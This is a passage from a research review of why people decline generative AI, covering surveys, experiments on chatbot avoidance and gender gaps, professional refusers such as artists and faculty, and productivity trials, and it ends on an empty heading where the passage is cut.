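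Distrust of the output ought to fade fastest, since developers work most directly on accuracy, but it may lag far behind improvements in the tools. The teacher who cancelled his subscription because of bad worksheets has no way of noticing that the tool now makes better ones. Three-quarters of the non-users Pew surveyed gave inaccuracy as a reason, and many of them must be judging from old experience or from what they have heard.

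People's fears for themselves are more varied. Worry about personal data depends on what companies do with the data and what the law allows, and a more capable assistant may need more information about its user. Fear of being replaced should grow as the tools get better. Fear of being judged for using AI was never common and will probably shrink as more people use it.

Objections on behalf of others concern the artists whose work went into training the models, the workers whose jobs are at stake, and the environment. More efficient computing could weaken the environmental objection, but a better image generator only makes things worse for an illustrator, so someone who refuses for her sake has more reason to refuse than before. (Interviews with artists and scientists who decline AI go further into these objections.)

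Gallup's 43 percent is the largest figure for ethical opposition, but "ethical" covers more than objections on behalf of others. Brigham Young University describes two surveys by Jacob Steffen, Taylor Wells and colleagues, most of them professors there. In the first survey, participants described situations in which they had chosen not to use generative AI and explained why. In the second, people rated how likely they would be to use AI in each of those situations and how much various concerns mattered to them.

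The four most common concerns were the quality of the output, ethics, risk, and the loss of human connection. Ethics here meant fear that using AI would be illegal, dishonest or immoral. A student who won't hand in a chatbot's essay because that would be cheating has an ethical reason, but it has nothing to do with how AI affects illustrators, and she may be happy to use the same chatbot to plan a holiday. If the employees Gallup surveyed understood the word as broadly, some of the 43 percent were worried about passing off a machine's work as their own, and a clear policy from their employer might resolve that worry.

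The wish for human connection is closely related to attachment to the work itself. The BYU surveys asked about situations such as writing eulogies and heartfelt messages. If the point of a message is that a particular person wrote it, better wording from an AI tool would not improve it. Wells similarly argues that students who hand over their coursework finish quickly but learn nothing. The solicitor who writes every client letter herself might cite either human connection or attachment to the work.

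The top reason in Gallup's survey, a preference for keeping current ways of working, could reflect this kind of attachment to the work or ordinary habit, and a single survey item can't separate them. Habit gives way when a tool appears in software people already use, but attachment doesn't, and it may get stronger if AI takes over the parts of a job that people enjoy.

It isn't possible to say how many non-users belong to each kind, and Eurostat's results suggest why. About 13 percent of European non-users chose privacy or "other" as their main reason. In the United States, Ford and Ford's figures imply that between a quarter and a third of non-users had actively opted out. If Europeans refuse AI at anything like the American rate, most European refusers must have chosen "no need" or one of the two answers about not knowing. "No need" is much more likely, since it is true of anyone who has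 decided to do without AI.

### How likely non-users are to start

Two-thirds of the non-users Pew surveyed thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 21 percent thought it at least somewhat likely. Pew asked this before it asked for their reasons, so the list of reasons can't have influenced these answers.

Spain offers a rough check on how long such attitudes last. According to INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026), 54.8 percent of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, up from 37.9 percent a year earlier. Non-users therefore went from 62.1 to 45.2 percent of that population:

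(62.1 − 45.2) / 62.1 = 27 percent fewer non-users in one year

If any of the 2025 users stopped, the number who started using AI must have been even higher. Some of the new users had almost certainly said in 2025 that AI was unnecessary. Only a third of that year's non-users had not said so, and more than four-fifths of that third would have had to start to account for the whole increase.

Use also rose faster among Spanish women than among men, narrowing the gap from 4.0 points to 1.1. Whatever had kept more women than men away from AI in 2025 was therefore not a settled objection for most of them.

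Americans have been taking up chatbots more slowly. Between Pew's polls of August 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults not using them fell by about a quarter, or a sixth per year. That is a little below the 21 percent of non-users who now expect to start, so their expectations may prove fairly accurate unless American use speeds up as Spanish use did. The people who start first are also likely to be the easiest to persuade, which would slow adoption later.

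Totals like these can't show which non-users changed their minds. INE could find out, because it replaces only a quarter of its sample homes each year. Among people who answered in both years, it could check whether those who cited privacy in 2025 were slower to start using AI than those who saw no need for it.

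## Experiments and close studies of people who decline

Most of the evidence so far comes from what people tell pollsters. A few researchers have offered people an AI tool and recorded who declined to use it. Others have questioned members of a single profession at length about why they avoid AI tools.

### Half the participants would not use a chatbot

The most direct evidence of people declining AI came by accident, from an experiment that researchers in Germany ran in September 2023 on online search and political attitudes. One group had to use a chatbot, and so many of its members quit that the dropouts became the subject of *Opting out of generative AI* (Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski, 2026).

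The 1,636 participants were German residents aged 25 to 64, from a commercial panel that pays people to answer surveys. They first answered questions about chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of three tasks about Germany's renewable energy law.

| Group | Task | Participants | Avoided the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Think about the law and write an opinion | 458 | 16.8% |
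| Web search | Look up its pros and cons online and paste in links | 444 | 30.9% |
| Chatbot | Ask Perplexity about it and paste in a link to the conversation | 734 | 51.0% |

Perplexity is a chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources. At the time, it ran on GPT-3.5, the same OpenAI model as ChatGPT, and did not require an account. Participants counted as avoiding a task if they quit the survey at that point or handed in something unrelated. Those in the chatbot group could avoid the task only by quitting and losing their payment, because the survey would not continue without a valid link.

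The 51 percent figure overstates how many people objected to the chatbot, because some panel members avoid any task that takes effort. The 20-point gap between the chatbot group and the search group is a better measure. It suggests that about one in five panel members would search the web for a paid survey but would not ask a chatbot.

Even that may be too high. Ulloa and colleagues argue that the chatbot task was the easier of the two, since participants only had to click, ask a question and copy a link. But someone who willingly chatted with Perplexity and then couldn't find the link to copy also counted as an avoider. The researchers checked the site regularly and received no complaints, but they did not ask participants how hard they found the task.

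Impatience doesn't seem to explain the avoidance. The researchers at first required everyone to spend five minutes on the task, but lifted this rule for the chatbot group when the panel company told them how many people were leaving. Avoidance then went up, probably because the keenest panel members had taken part first.

### Education and the chatbot task

About 74 percent of participants with no more than an elementary school education or its equivalent avoided the chatbot. This figure is rough, because the chatbot group probably included fewer than a hundred such people. But the same team had already seen an education gap outside the experiment, when it tracked the web browsing of 1,376 Germans through ChatGPT's first 11 months. Better-educated people were more likely to start using ChatGPT (Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025, *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany*).

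It is less clear that education matters for chatbots in particular, because less educated people also avoided the search task more often. Ulloa and colleagues compared how steeply avoidance fell with education in the chatbot and search groups with how steeply it fell in the writing group. The odds ratios were almost the same, at 0.34 for the chatbot and 0.36 for web search, where 1 means no difference from the writing group and a smaller number means a steeper fall.

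When the researchers also allowed for the effects of age and sex in each group, the education result for the chatbot just missed statistical significance in their main analysis (p = 0.056), though it held in two other analyses that weighted the sample differently. The result for web search held in the main analysis. Ulloa and colleagues conclude that less educated people avoid technology in general and chatbots a little more. The general avoidance is well supported, but the odds ratios show little sign of the extra avoidance of chatbots.

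Only 30 percent of the avoiders had ever used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent of those who did the task. On seven-point scales, avoiders expected chatbots to be less easy to use (3.8 against 4.8) and were less sure that they had the means to use one (3.7 against 4.9). But they were no more anxious about AI and saw no more disadvantages in it.

Ulloa and colleagues define avoidance as deliberate refusal, or breaking off, when someone has both the chance and the need to use a chatbot. Someone who closes a survey because she doesn't know what to type has declined, but she hasn't decided against AI. Many of the avoiders were probably more like her than like someone who objects to AI.

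The experiment also shows how other studies of AI could give skewed results if they analyse only the people who finish. Experienced users made up 44 percent of the chatbot group at the start but 58 percent of those who finished, and the finishers included hardly anyone from the least educated group.

More recent experiments point the other way. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45, some of whom did a business task without AI. Afterwards the researchers offered those people a tutorial and a look at the task with the AI assistant switched on. About 62 percent were interested, and the share was almost the same among less educated (61 percent) and more educated participants (63 percent). In a learning experiment, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), people who had to study without AI dropped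 out more often.

Neither study repeats the German experiment. Saying yes to an optional tutorial is easier than doing an assigned task, and people who dislike AI may never have signed up. Still, chatbots were much less familiar in 2023, so the 51 percent figure probably reflects that year more than people's willingness now.

### Danish workers who expected to save time

Inexperience can't explain as much of the non-use in Denmark. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed people who nearly all knew about ChatGPT and had work it could speed up. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they invited 100,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. About 18,000 responded, and Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of their pay,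 education and work history.

By then 41 percent had used ChatGPT for work, ranging from 65 percent of marketing professionals to 12 percent of financial advisers. Only 29 percent had done so in the previous two weeks, so more than a quarter of those who had ever used it at work did so only occasionally or had stopped. Users already earned slightly more than their colleagues before ChatGPT existed, which complicates later comparisons of pay.

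Within the same occupation, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use ChatGPT for work. The gap was 14 points after Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for age, experience, earnings and wealth, and 12 points when they compared colleagues in the same workplace doing the same kinds of task. So job differences did not explain most of the gap. Doubts about the tool did not explain it either, since women thought ChatGPT could halve the time needed for 37 percent of their occupation's tasks and men said 38 percent.

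Both male and female workers often had no plans to use ChatGPT for tasks they thought it could speed up. When they thought it could halve the time a task took, only about 23 percent intended to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Among people who had never used ChatGPT, the figure was 3.3 percent.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked these workers what was stopping them. The most common answers were that they needed training (42 percent) and that their employer restricted ChatGPT (36 percent). Fewer than 9 percent said they were afraid of becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Women were more likely than men to say they needed training, while men more often mentioned employers' restrictions and confidential data.

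Reasons also varied by occupation. Financial advisers and lawyers, who handle sensitive information, were more likely to run into restrictions. Customer service staff feared being replaced, and journalists and teachers said ChatGPT would make their jobs less enjoyable.

People who say they need training to use ChatGPT may sometimes be politely declining. It takes no special technical skill, and Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that part of the stated need is reluctance to try it, because people who had tried it were 28 percent less likely to say they needed training. But the answer isn't always an excuse, since 13 percent of those who had used ChatGPT and thought it could halve their time on a task still said they needed training first.

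Humlum and Vestergaard's survey also included an experiment in which randomly selected workers saw experts' estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own job tasks. The workers' beliefs changed and had not reverted two weeks later. Their plans to use ChatGPT hardly changed, and their actual use over those two weeks did not change. Women's beliefs and plans responded more than men's, but women didn't use it more either.

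Two weeks is a short time, and a financial adviser whose bank blocks ChatGPT can't start using it after learning of its benefits. The workers were also fairly optimistic already, which limited how much the information could change their views. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that telling people about AI's benefits is enough to turn non-users into users. It also suggests that "no need", the most common answer in general surveys, doesn't fully explain why office workers don't use AI, since these people saw a use for ChatGPT and still didn't use it.

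### Whether equal access closes the gender gap

If women used AI less because they had less access to it, equal access should close the gap. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) tested this as part of a wider review of 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people. According to *Are Women Missing Out on AI*, the test used two field studies in Kenya. In one, 640 small business owners got access to an AI business mentor on WhatsApp, and in the other, researchers offered 17,541 Facebook users the chance to try an AI chatbot.

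Women still used AI less than men in these studies. Roberto (2025), in *Gender Divide on AI Adoption*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that equal access "does not appear to fully close the gap", though access may account for part of it.

The German experiment also tested equal access, though it wasn't designed to. Everyone in the chatbot group got the same free link and illustrated instructions. Women were still more likely than men to avoid the chatbot after the researchers adjusted for differences in the writing group, but there was no such gap for web search.

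Offering people access to a tool removes its cost and the trouble of finding it, but doesn't give them spare time, confidence or a manager's approval. A woman who turns down the offer has therefore not necessarily refused AI on principle. The Danish results suggest that training is the more promising remedy, but Humlum and Vestergaard only showed people information and did not test training.

*A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) reports on an update by three researchers from the Kenyan studies, which combines 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Across about 319,000 people, 47.8 percent of men and 39.3 percent of women used generative AI, so men were 22 percent more likely to use it. The gap has narrowed since the Kenyan studies but has been stuck at about 16 percent since early 2025.

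That average covers gaps ranging from 16 points among Danish office workers in 2023 to 1.1 points in Spain's latest national survey. In PsyPost's *New research reveals staggering gender gap in ChatGPT adoption*, Humlum calls his figure a picture of ChatGPT's first year and says the gap could narrow or widen.

### Why people in different professions decline

Software developers who don't use AI mostly give practical reasons. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. One in five, or only about 40 people, did not use generative AI, mainly because they lacked the skill or time to start, saw no need for it or thought the tools weren't mature enough.

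In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) questioned 868 scientists who write code and found that students and less experienced programmers used AI tools the most. In Denmark, too, workers with more years in their occupation were less likely to have used ChatGPT. Danish workers were also about twice as likely to think it saved experts less time than non-experts as to think the reverse. Some experienced workers who decline AI may therefore be right that they have little to gain.

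What colleagues say about AI is an unreliable guide to what non-users are missing. Among the scientists O'Brien and colleagues studied, the best predictor of how productive people felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they accepted at once. Someone who accepts two hundred lines without reading them may feel very productive before discovering that one of them is wrong.

Prohorovs, Užule and Tsaryk (2026), in *Understanding higher education students' reluctance to adopt GenAI in learning*, surveyed 945 students at three universities in Latvia and Ukraine, of whom 22 percent did not use generative AI in their studies. Their most common reasons were doubt that it works (46.9 percent), too little information (26.5 percent) and not knowing how to use it (19.7 percent). Older, part-time, distance and graduate students were the least likely to use it. Many of them probably have less contact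 with classmates who could show them how.

University teachers talk more about their professional identity. For *Opting Out of AI*, Shata (2025) surveyed 294 humanities and social science faculty at two American public universities in 2024. A third of them did not use generative AI. Some gave practical reasons, such as "I'm busy enough without one more thing to learn." Others saw AI as a threat to their integrity as scholars. One wrote, "When I put my name on something, it is my own."

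Shata asked users and non-users about the same worries, so it is possible to see which ones separate the two groups.

| Major concern | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 43% | 73% |
| Plagiarism | 55% | 69% |
| Copyright | 47% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 58% |
| Losing one's job | 8% | 14% |

Doubts about accuracy were as common among users as among non-users, so they can't have done much to keep people away. Originality is the worry that sets non-users apart, by 30 points. (Shata's text states that users were the more concerned group overall, with an average score of 1.94 against 1.77. But those averages match the published percentages only if 1 stands for a major concern, so the lower score means that non-users worried more.)

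Even so, worry may not be the main factor in who starts using AI. Among the roughly 100 non-users, people more comfortable with technology in general were more likely to say they would take up AI. Their level of concern about AI had no statistically significant effect, although it came close.

The strongest opposition comes from artists. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. 85 percent never used generative AI in their work, and 92 percent strongly disliked it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States for about an hour each, and eight of them never used generative AI.

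### Who ended up in these studies

| Study | People | How they came to take part | Did not use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giray and colleagues | 204 software practitioners | Not a random sample | 20% |
| Prohorovs and colleagues | 945 students | Survey at three universities | 22% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 868 scientists who program | Mailing lists, newsletters and online groups | At least 24% |
| Shata | 294 university teachers | Emails to staff at two universities | 34% |
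| Taylor and colleagues | 15 queer artists | Web form shared on Reddit and Twitter | 8 of 15 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists | One researcher's contacts, social media and a convention | 85% |

The last column can't show which profession refuses AI most, because people chose whether to answer. Jiang and colleagues checked that respondents recruited online were artists by asking for evidence such as a portfolio. But they presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on work, and acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. The survey also spread largely through the social network of one researcher, a professional illustrator.

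If only half of all professional visual artists strongly disliked AI, they would have to be 11.5 times as likely to respond as the rest to produce the survey's 92 percent (92 / 8 = 11.5). That is a large difference, but people seldom fill in an unpaid questionnaire about something that doesn't bother them. Most professional artists may well dislike AI, but the survey can't establish whether the share is nearer 60 percent or 90.

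Taylor and colleagues asked for artists with positive or negative attitudes toward AI but heard mostly from critics, so they focused on why people didn't use it. Their 15 interviewees were 20 to 33 years old, and only one made a living mainly from art. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common a view is, and they can easily miss one. If a tenth of queer artists held some opinion, interviews with 15 randomly chosen queer artists would miss it about a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21).

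Interviews can show the reasoning behind a questionnaire answer such as "ethically opposed." The artists and teachers interviewed had thought about which uses of AI they could accept, and they disagreed with one another.

### How refusers draw the line

Some artists are selective users, who use AI for business tasks but not for their art. Jiang and colleagues heard from one who used ChatGPT to find marketing keywords for Amazon and another who used AI to transcribe meetings, but hardly any chose to use it for pictures. In *Resistance to Generative AI*, Wells, Steffen and colleagues (2025) found that, among experienced users in general, a person's need for social connection affected whether they kept AI out of a task.

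Other artists' objections depend on where the AI company got its training data. One illustrator tried Midjourney, an image generator, while it was in testing, but gave it up on learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission. A fan artist interviewed by Taylor and colleagues compared this to tracing. Tracing another fan's drawing is taboo, but tracing a template published for that purpose is fine because its creator agreed to it. By the same reasoning, a model trained only on work that artists had volunteered would be more acceptable.

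Consent would not satisfy everyone. One fan artist worried that people could still use a model trained with consent to make images that the original artists would hate, and a potter and printmaker did not trust companies to honour an opt-out. Several interviewees cared more about money than data. They had few objections to someone playing with AI at home but objected when a business used it to avoid paying an illustrator.

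People who decline AI can hold themselves to a strict standard. One interviewee felt guilty about using a chatbot once, to explain a technical concept, and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values". She would have counted as a user in a survey of whether people had ever used AI.

Some artists stopped using AI only because it didn't work well enough. One illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey tried to make still images and short animations with it and never got a usable result.

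### AI work that comes back through clients and employers

Artists who won't use AI still have to deal with what other people make with it. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 45 percent of respondents came across AI-generated images in their work every day and another 25 percent every week. Some clients send an AI image and ask the artist to develop it, so the artist can either work from that image or turn down the job. One 3D artist who did not use image generators had received such images from clients and "had to springboard off" them.

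About a third of the artists said clients or managers encouraged them to use AI, a third said they were discouraged from using it, and a third reported neither. Those under pressure to use it tended to be employees, while many freelancers had clients who didn't want it, often because of concerns about copyright, quality or reputation. One illustrator found that publishers enforced a ban on AI while advertisers were more relaxed.

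Employees have less room to refuse. One reported a boss saying that staff who wanted a future at the company had to embrace AI, even though every department that tried it had found that it did some things much worse. Another said that AI was encouraged so strongly that it felt mandatory. People who never use AI can also face shorter deadlines, and a third of the artists said that clients or employers now expected work sooner. If an employer sets the schedule by how fast the work goes with AI, an illustrator who draws by hand has to work longer hours or miss the deadline.

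Software companies add to the problem. A graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop and kept having to switch off new AI features in other programs. An illustrator had given up all Adobe products, fearing that the company would train AI on clients' work.

Of the artists surveyed, 54 percent said generative AI had reduced their income, and 75 percent said it had made their job or client base less secure. These figures don't measure the cost of refusing AI. An illustrator who took up Midjourney would still be competing with clients who can generate their own pictures, and might lose customers who wanted handmade work. Measuring the cost of refusing would require comparing similar artists who did and did not take up the tools, and nearly everyone in this survey had refused.

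Refusing also takes work. Some artists now record themselves drawing so they can prove a picture is theirs if accused of using AI. The potter and printmaker no longer puts art online and shows it only in person, so that AI companies and a fast-fashion brand can't copy it. This artist doesn't make a living from art, but a freelance illustrator who did the same would be much harder for new clients to find.

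## Trials of work done with and without AI

Trials that give AI to some workers but not others are the most direct way to measure how much output people give up by not using it, though lower output may not lead to lower pay.

### The first studies

Later papers on AI and productivity often cite three studies of early chatbots, which the economist Imas summarises in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review. Noy and Zhang asked 444 college-educated professionals to write things like press releases and gave a random subset ChatGPT. That group finished 0.8 standard deviations faster, and graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated their work 0.4 standard deviations higher. If writing times follow a bell curve, a writer of average speed using ChatGPT would have finished faster than nearly four-fifths of the people working without it.

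Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 percent, while the most skilled gained very little and sometimes did slightly worse work. This was not a randomised trial, so the result depends on whether the agents who got the assistant early were similar to those who got it late.

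Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the model's ability, consultants who had it completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work that graders rated 40 percent better. On a task outside the model's ability, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers. A consultant who refused AI would have done worse on most of the work but better on that task.

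*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research up to 2025, reports usual gains from AI of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Some of the gains on such tasks may come from people pasting in the chatbot's answer unchanged, in which case the trial mostly measured how well the chatbot does the task alone.

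### METR's trials of experienced programmers

The best-known evidence that workers can opt out of AI without losing anything comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

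Over 246 tasks of about two hours each, the programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The setting made it hard for AI to help. These programmers knew their code very well, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines, and reviewers held contributions to strict standards. The programmers used tools from the first half of 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because only 16 people took part, the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is no use in other kinds of work.

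METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Chance could explain either result. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it.

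Some developers declined to take part. Others took part but withheld certain tasks from the trial, which 30 to 50 percent reported doing in METR's surveys. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to work without AI.

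Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI cuts six of them to 3.6 hours each and the other four to one hour each.

All ten tasks: 40 hours by hand, 25.6 hours with AI, a saving of 36 percent
The six dull ones only: 24 hours by hand, 21.6 hours with AI, a saving of 10 percent

If he can't face doing the other four by hand and leaves them out, the trial will show a saving of 10 percent. The measurements would be accurate, but the result would miss most of what he loses by giving up AI.

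The first trial may have had a similar problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. AI's true effect may therefore also have been better than the measured 19 percent slowdown, though nobody knows by how much.

### Trials with newer tools

Newer trials deserve the most weight because AI has improved quickly. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports one of the most careful, which Cruces and colleagues ran in Argentina between September and November 2025. Participants had to answer an email from a boss by working out what had gone wrong in a business and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

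The AI assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. This narrowed the more educated group's lead from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. A less educated person who turned down AI would therefore have fallen much further behind colleagues who used it than a more educated person would.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks from their own professions, either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages. Participants earned a flat fee for each acceptable piece of work, so their earnings per minute rose with their speed. With AI they earned 81 percent more per minute, before bonuses for quality, and graders rated their work 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale.

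The gains came mostly from analysis and writing. On tasks with several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. This finding is probably out of date, because Merali's participants had only a text chatbot, whereas newer assistants called agents can carry out such steps themselves.

The most recent large study of agents comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined tens of thousands of the company's engineers between January and April 2026, after Microsoft introduced Claude Code and a similar tool, Copilot CLI. Engineers who took up the tools merged an estimated 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted all four months. A merged pull request is a batch of code changes that colleagues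 have accepted into a project.

Engineers chose whether to use these tools, so adopters may have differed from other engineers to begin with. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated what adopters would have produced without the tools, based on their earlier output and the output of engineers who never used either tool. As a check, they repeated the calculation as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling ahead, but it can't rule out that they happened to start busier projects in January. A merged pull request may also be tiny or badly written. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced them.

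The 24 percent is also only part of what developers give up by refusing AI. Microsoft's engineers already had an older version of Copilot in their code editors, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the newest tools. In earlier randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers, Cui and colleagues found that the older kind of assistant raised completed pull requests by 26 percent. If the two gains multiply, a developer with both would complete 1.26 × 1.24 = 1.56 times as many pull requests as one with neither, so the developer with neither would complete about 36 percent fewer (1 − 1/1.56). This is a rough guess, since someone who gains a lot from an agent may no longer benefit much from the older assistant.

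### Why older results may understate the cost today

Most of the published trials tested tools that suggest the next lines of code or answer questions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) makes this point about all the earlier literature it reviews, including the three studies above. With an agent, a programmer can hand over an entire job and work on something else while it runs. Some people in METR's second trial did this and then had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

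The models behind the tools have improved too. Merali estimated that each year of progress cut the time people needed for a task by 8 percent. At that rate, a task that took an hour with the first ChatGPT would take about 47 minutes with a model released three years later (60 × 0.92³). The rate may be too high, because Merali's analysis treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so some of the 8 percent could be the benefit of having any model at all. He also found that people did not hand in better work when they used better models, perhaps because people stopped once the work was good enough.

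In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that models trained with ten times as much computing power sped up translation by a further 12.3 percent. By that measure, a translator who refuses to use AI gives up more speed each year as models are trained with more computing power, even if she works the same way as before.

Users also improve with practice. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by three economists who run a national survey of AI use, reports that people who have used generative AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks. Trials that give participants a chatbot for half an hour don't measure the effects of this experience.

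### What workers say they save

Surveys give much smaller figures than trials. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ask Americans who used AI at work in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. By this measure, AI saved 2.2 percent of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026).

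Much of the difference from the trials is arithmetic. The 2.2 percent is an average over everyone with a job, and non-users count as saving nothing. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of workers who had used AI that week at 39.2 percent, and the share of working hours in which AI helped at 6.3 percent. So we can estimate:

Saving per user: 2.2 / 39.2 = about 5.5 percent of working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week
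Saving on the work that AI helped with: 2.2 / (6.3 + 2.2) = about 26 percent

The second figure is well within the range del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give for field experiments. Someone who refuses AI might therefore take a third longer on tasks it could help with and still lose only a couple of hours a week.

The time saved per user has barely changed since November 2024, when the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* put it at 5.4 percent of work hours. Other evidence suggests AI has become more useful, but the survey could miss some of that gain because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours. Someone whose saving grew from five hours to fifteen would give the same answer both times. People who started using AI recently may also have less use for it, which would pull the average down.

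*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) uses a survey of 5,512 South Korean workers conducted for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. People who had used AI in the past week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, though about half reported almost no change. They also rated their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. Time saved and extra output were practically uncorrelated (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time to rest during the working day.

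If so, a worker in Korea who refuses AI loses break time more than output. But the correlation doesn't establish this, because it would also be zero if AI had raised everyone's output by 10 percent, however much time each person saved. More than a third of users reported producing less than before, which is hard to reconcile with the trials and may mean that people found the question confusing. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 85 percent of chatbot users in Denmark said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

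Both methods can mislead. Workers are poor at estimating how much time AI saves them. METR's programmers thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people also overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. But questions about time miss the benefit to workers who used AI to do better work in the same hours.

Trials measure time and quality properly, but usually on tasks chosen because they fit into an experiment. Imas points out that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for code review. Trials also tend to give participants training and a reason to use the tool. They are therefore better evidence than surveys of what people who opt out lose on a particular task, but worse evidence of what they lose over a week.

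### Who forgoes the most

In most studies, less skilled or less experienced people gain more from AI, so they lose more by avoiding it. The main exception is the Kenyan study of small business owners, which measured both their use of the AI mentor and their business results. On average the mentor made no clear difference to revenue or profit, but some owners did better with it and others did worse.

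| People | Effect of AI on the less skilled, experienced or educated | Effect on the more skilled, experienced or educated |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-support agents | 30–35% more issues resolved per hour | Very small |
| Consultants, on tasks that suited GPT-4 | About 43% better performance | About 17% better |
| Argentine adults | Score up 1.24 standard deviations | Score up 0.83 |
| Kenyan business owners | Results 8–10% worse | Results about 15% better |

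The first three groups had tasks that someone else had defined. A business owner has to decide which advice to follow, and a struggling one may be worse at spotting bad advice. If that explains the difference, AI helps novices most when the task is clear and experts most when the hard part is judging the answer. The learning trial in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* is consistent with this. People's grades and prior knowledge did not predict how much AI helped them, but their skill at questioning it and checking its answers did.

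Programmers don't clearly follow either pattern. At Microsoft, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than mid-level engineers. The juniors were slightly less likely to try the tools, so some of those who stood to gain most didn't use them.

The type of task matters at least as much as the person. Korean workers reported the largest time savings in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8 percent) and in preparing teaching materials (9.8 percent). People said AI made the work take longer for 10 of the 156 tasks Suh and Oh analysed, mostly physical coordination and handling complaints.

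Even one person's gains from AI vary with how familiar the work is. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review, reports that support agents gained more on rare problems than on common ones, and that AI note-taking saved time mainly for doctors who were slow at writing notes. By that logic, the solicitor who uses a chatbot on long judgments but writes her own client letters has divided her work sensibly, because she has written thousands of letters and may be reading each judgment for the first time.

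### Why the average gain may not apply to refusers

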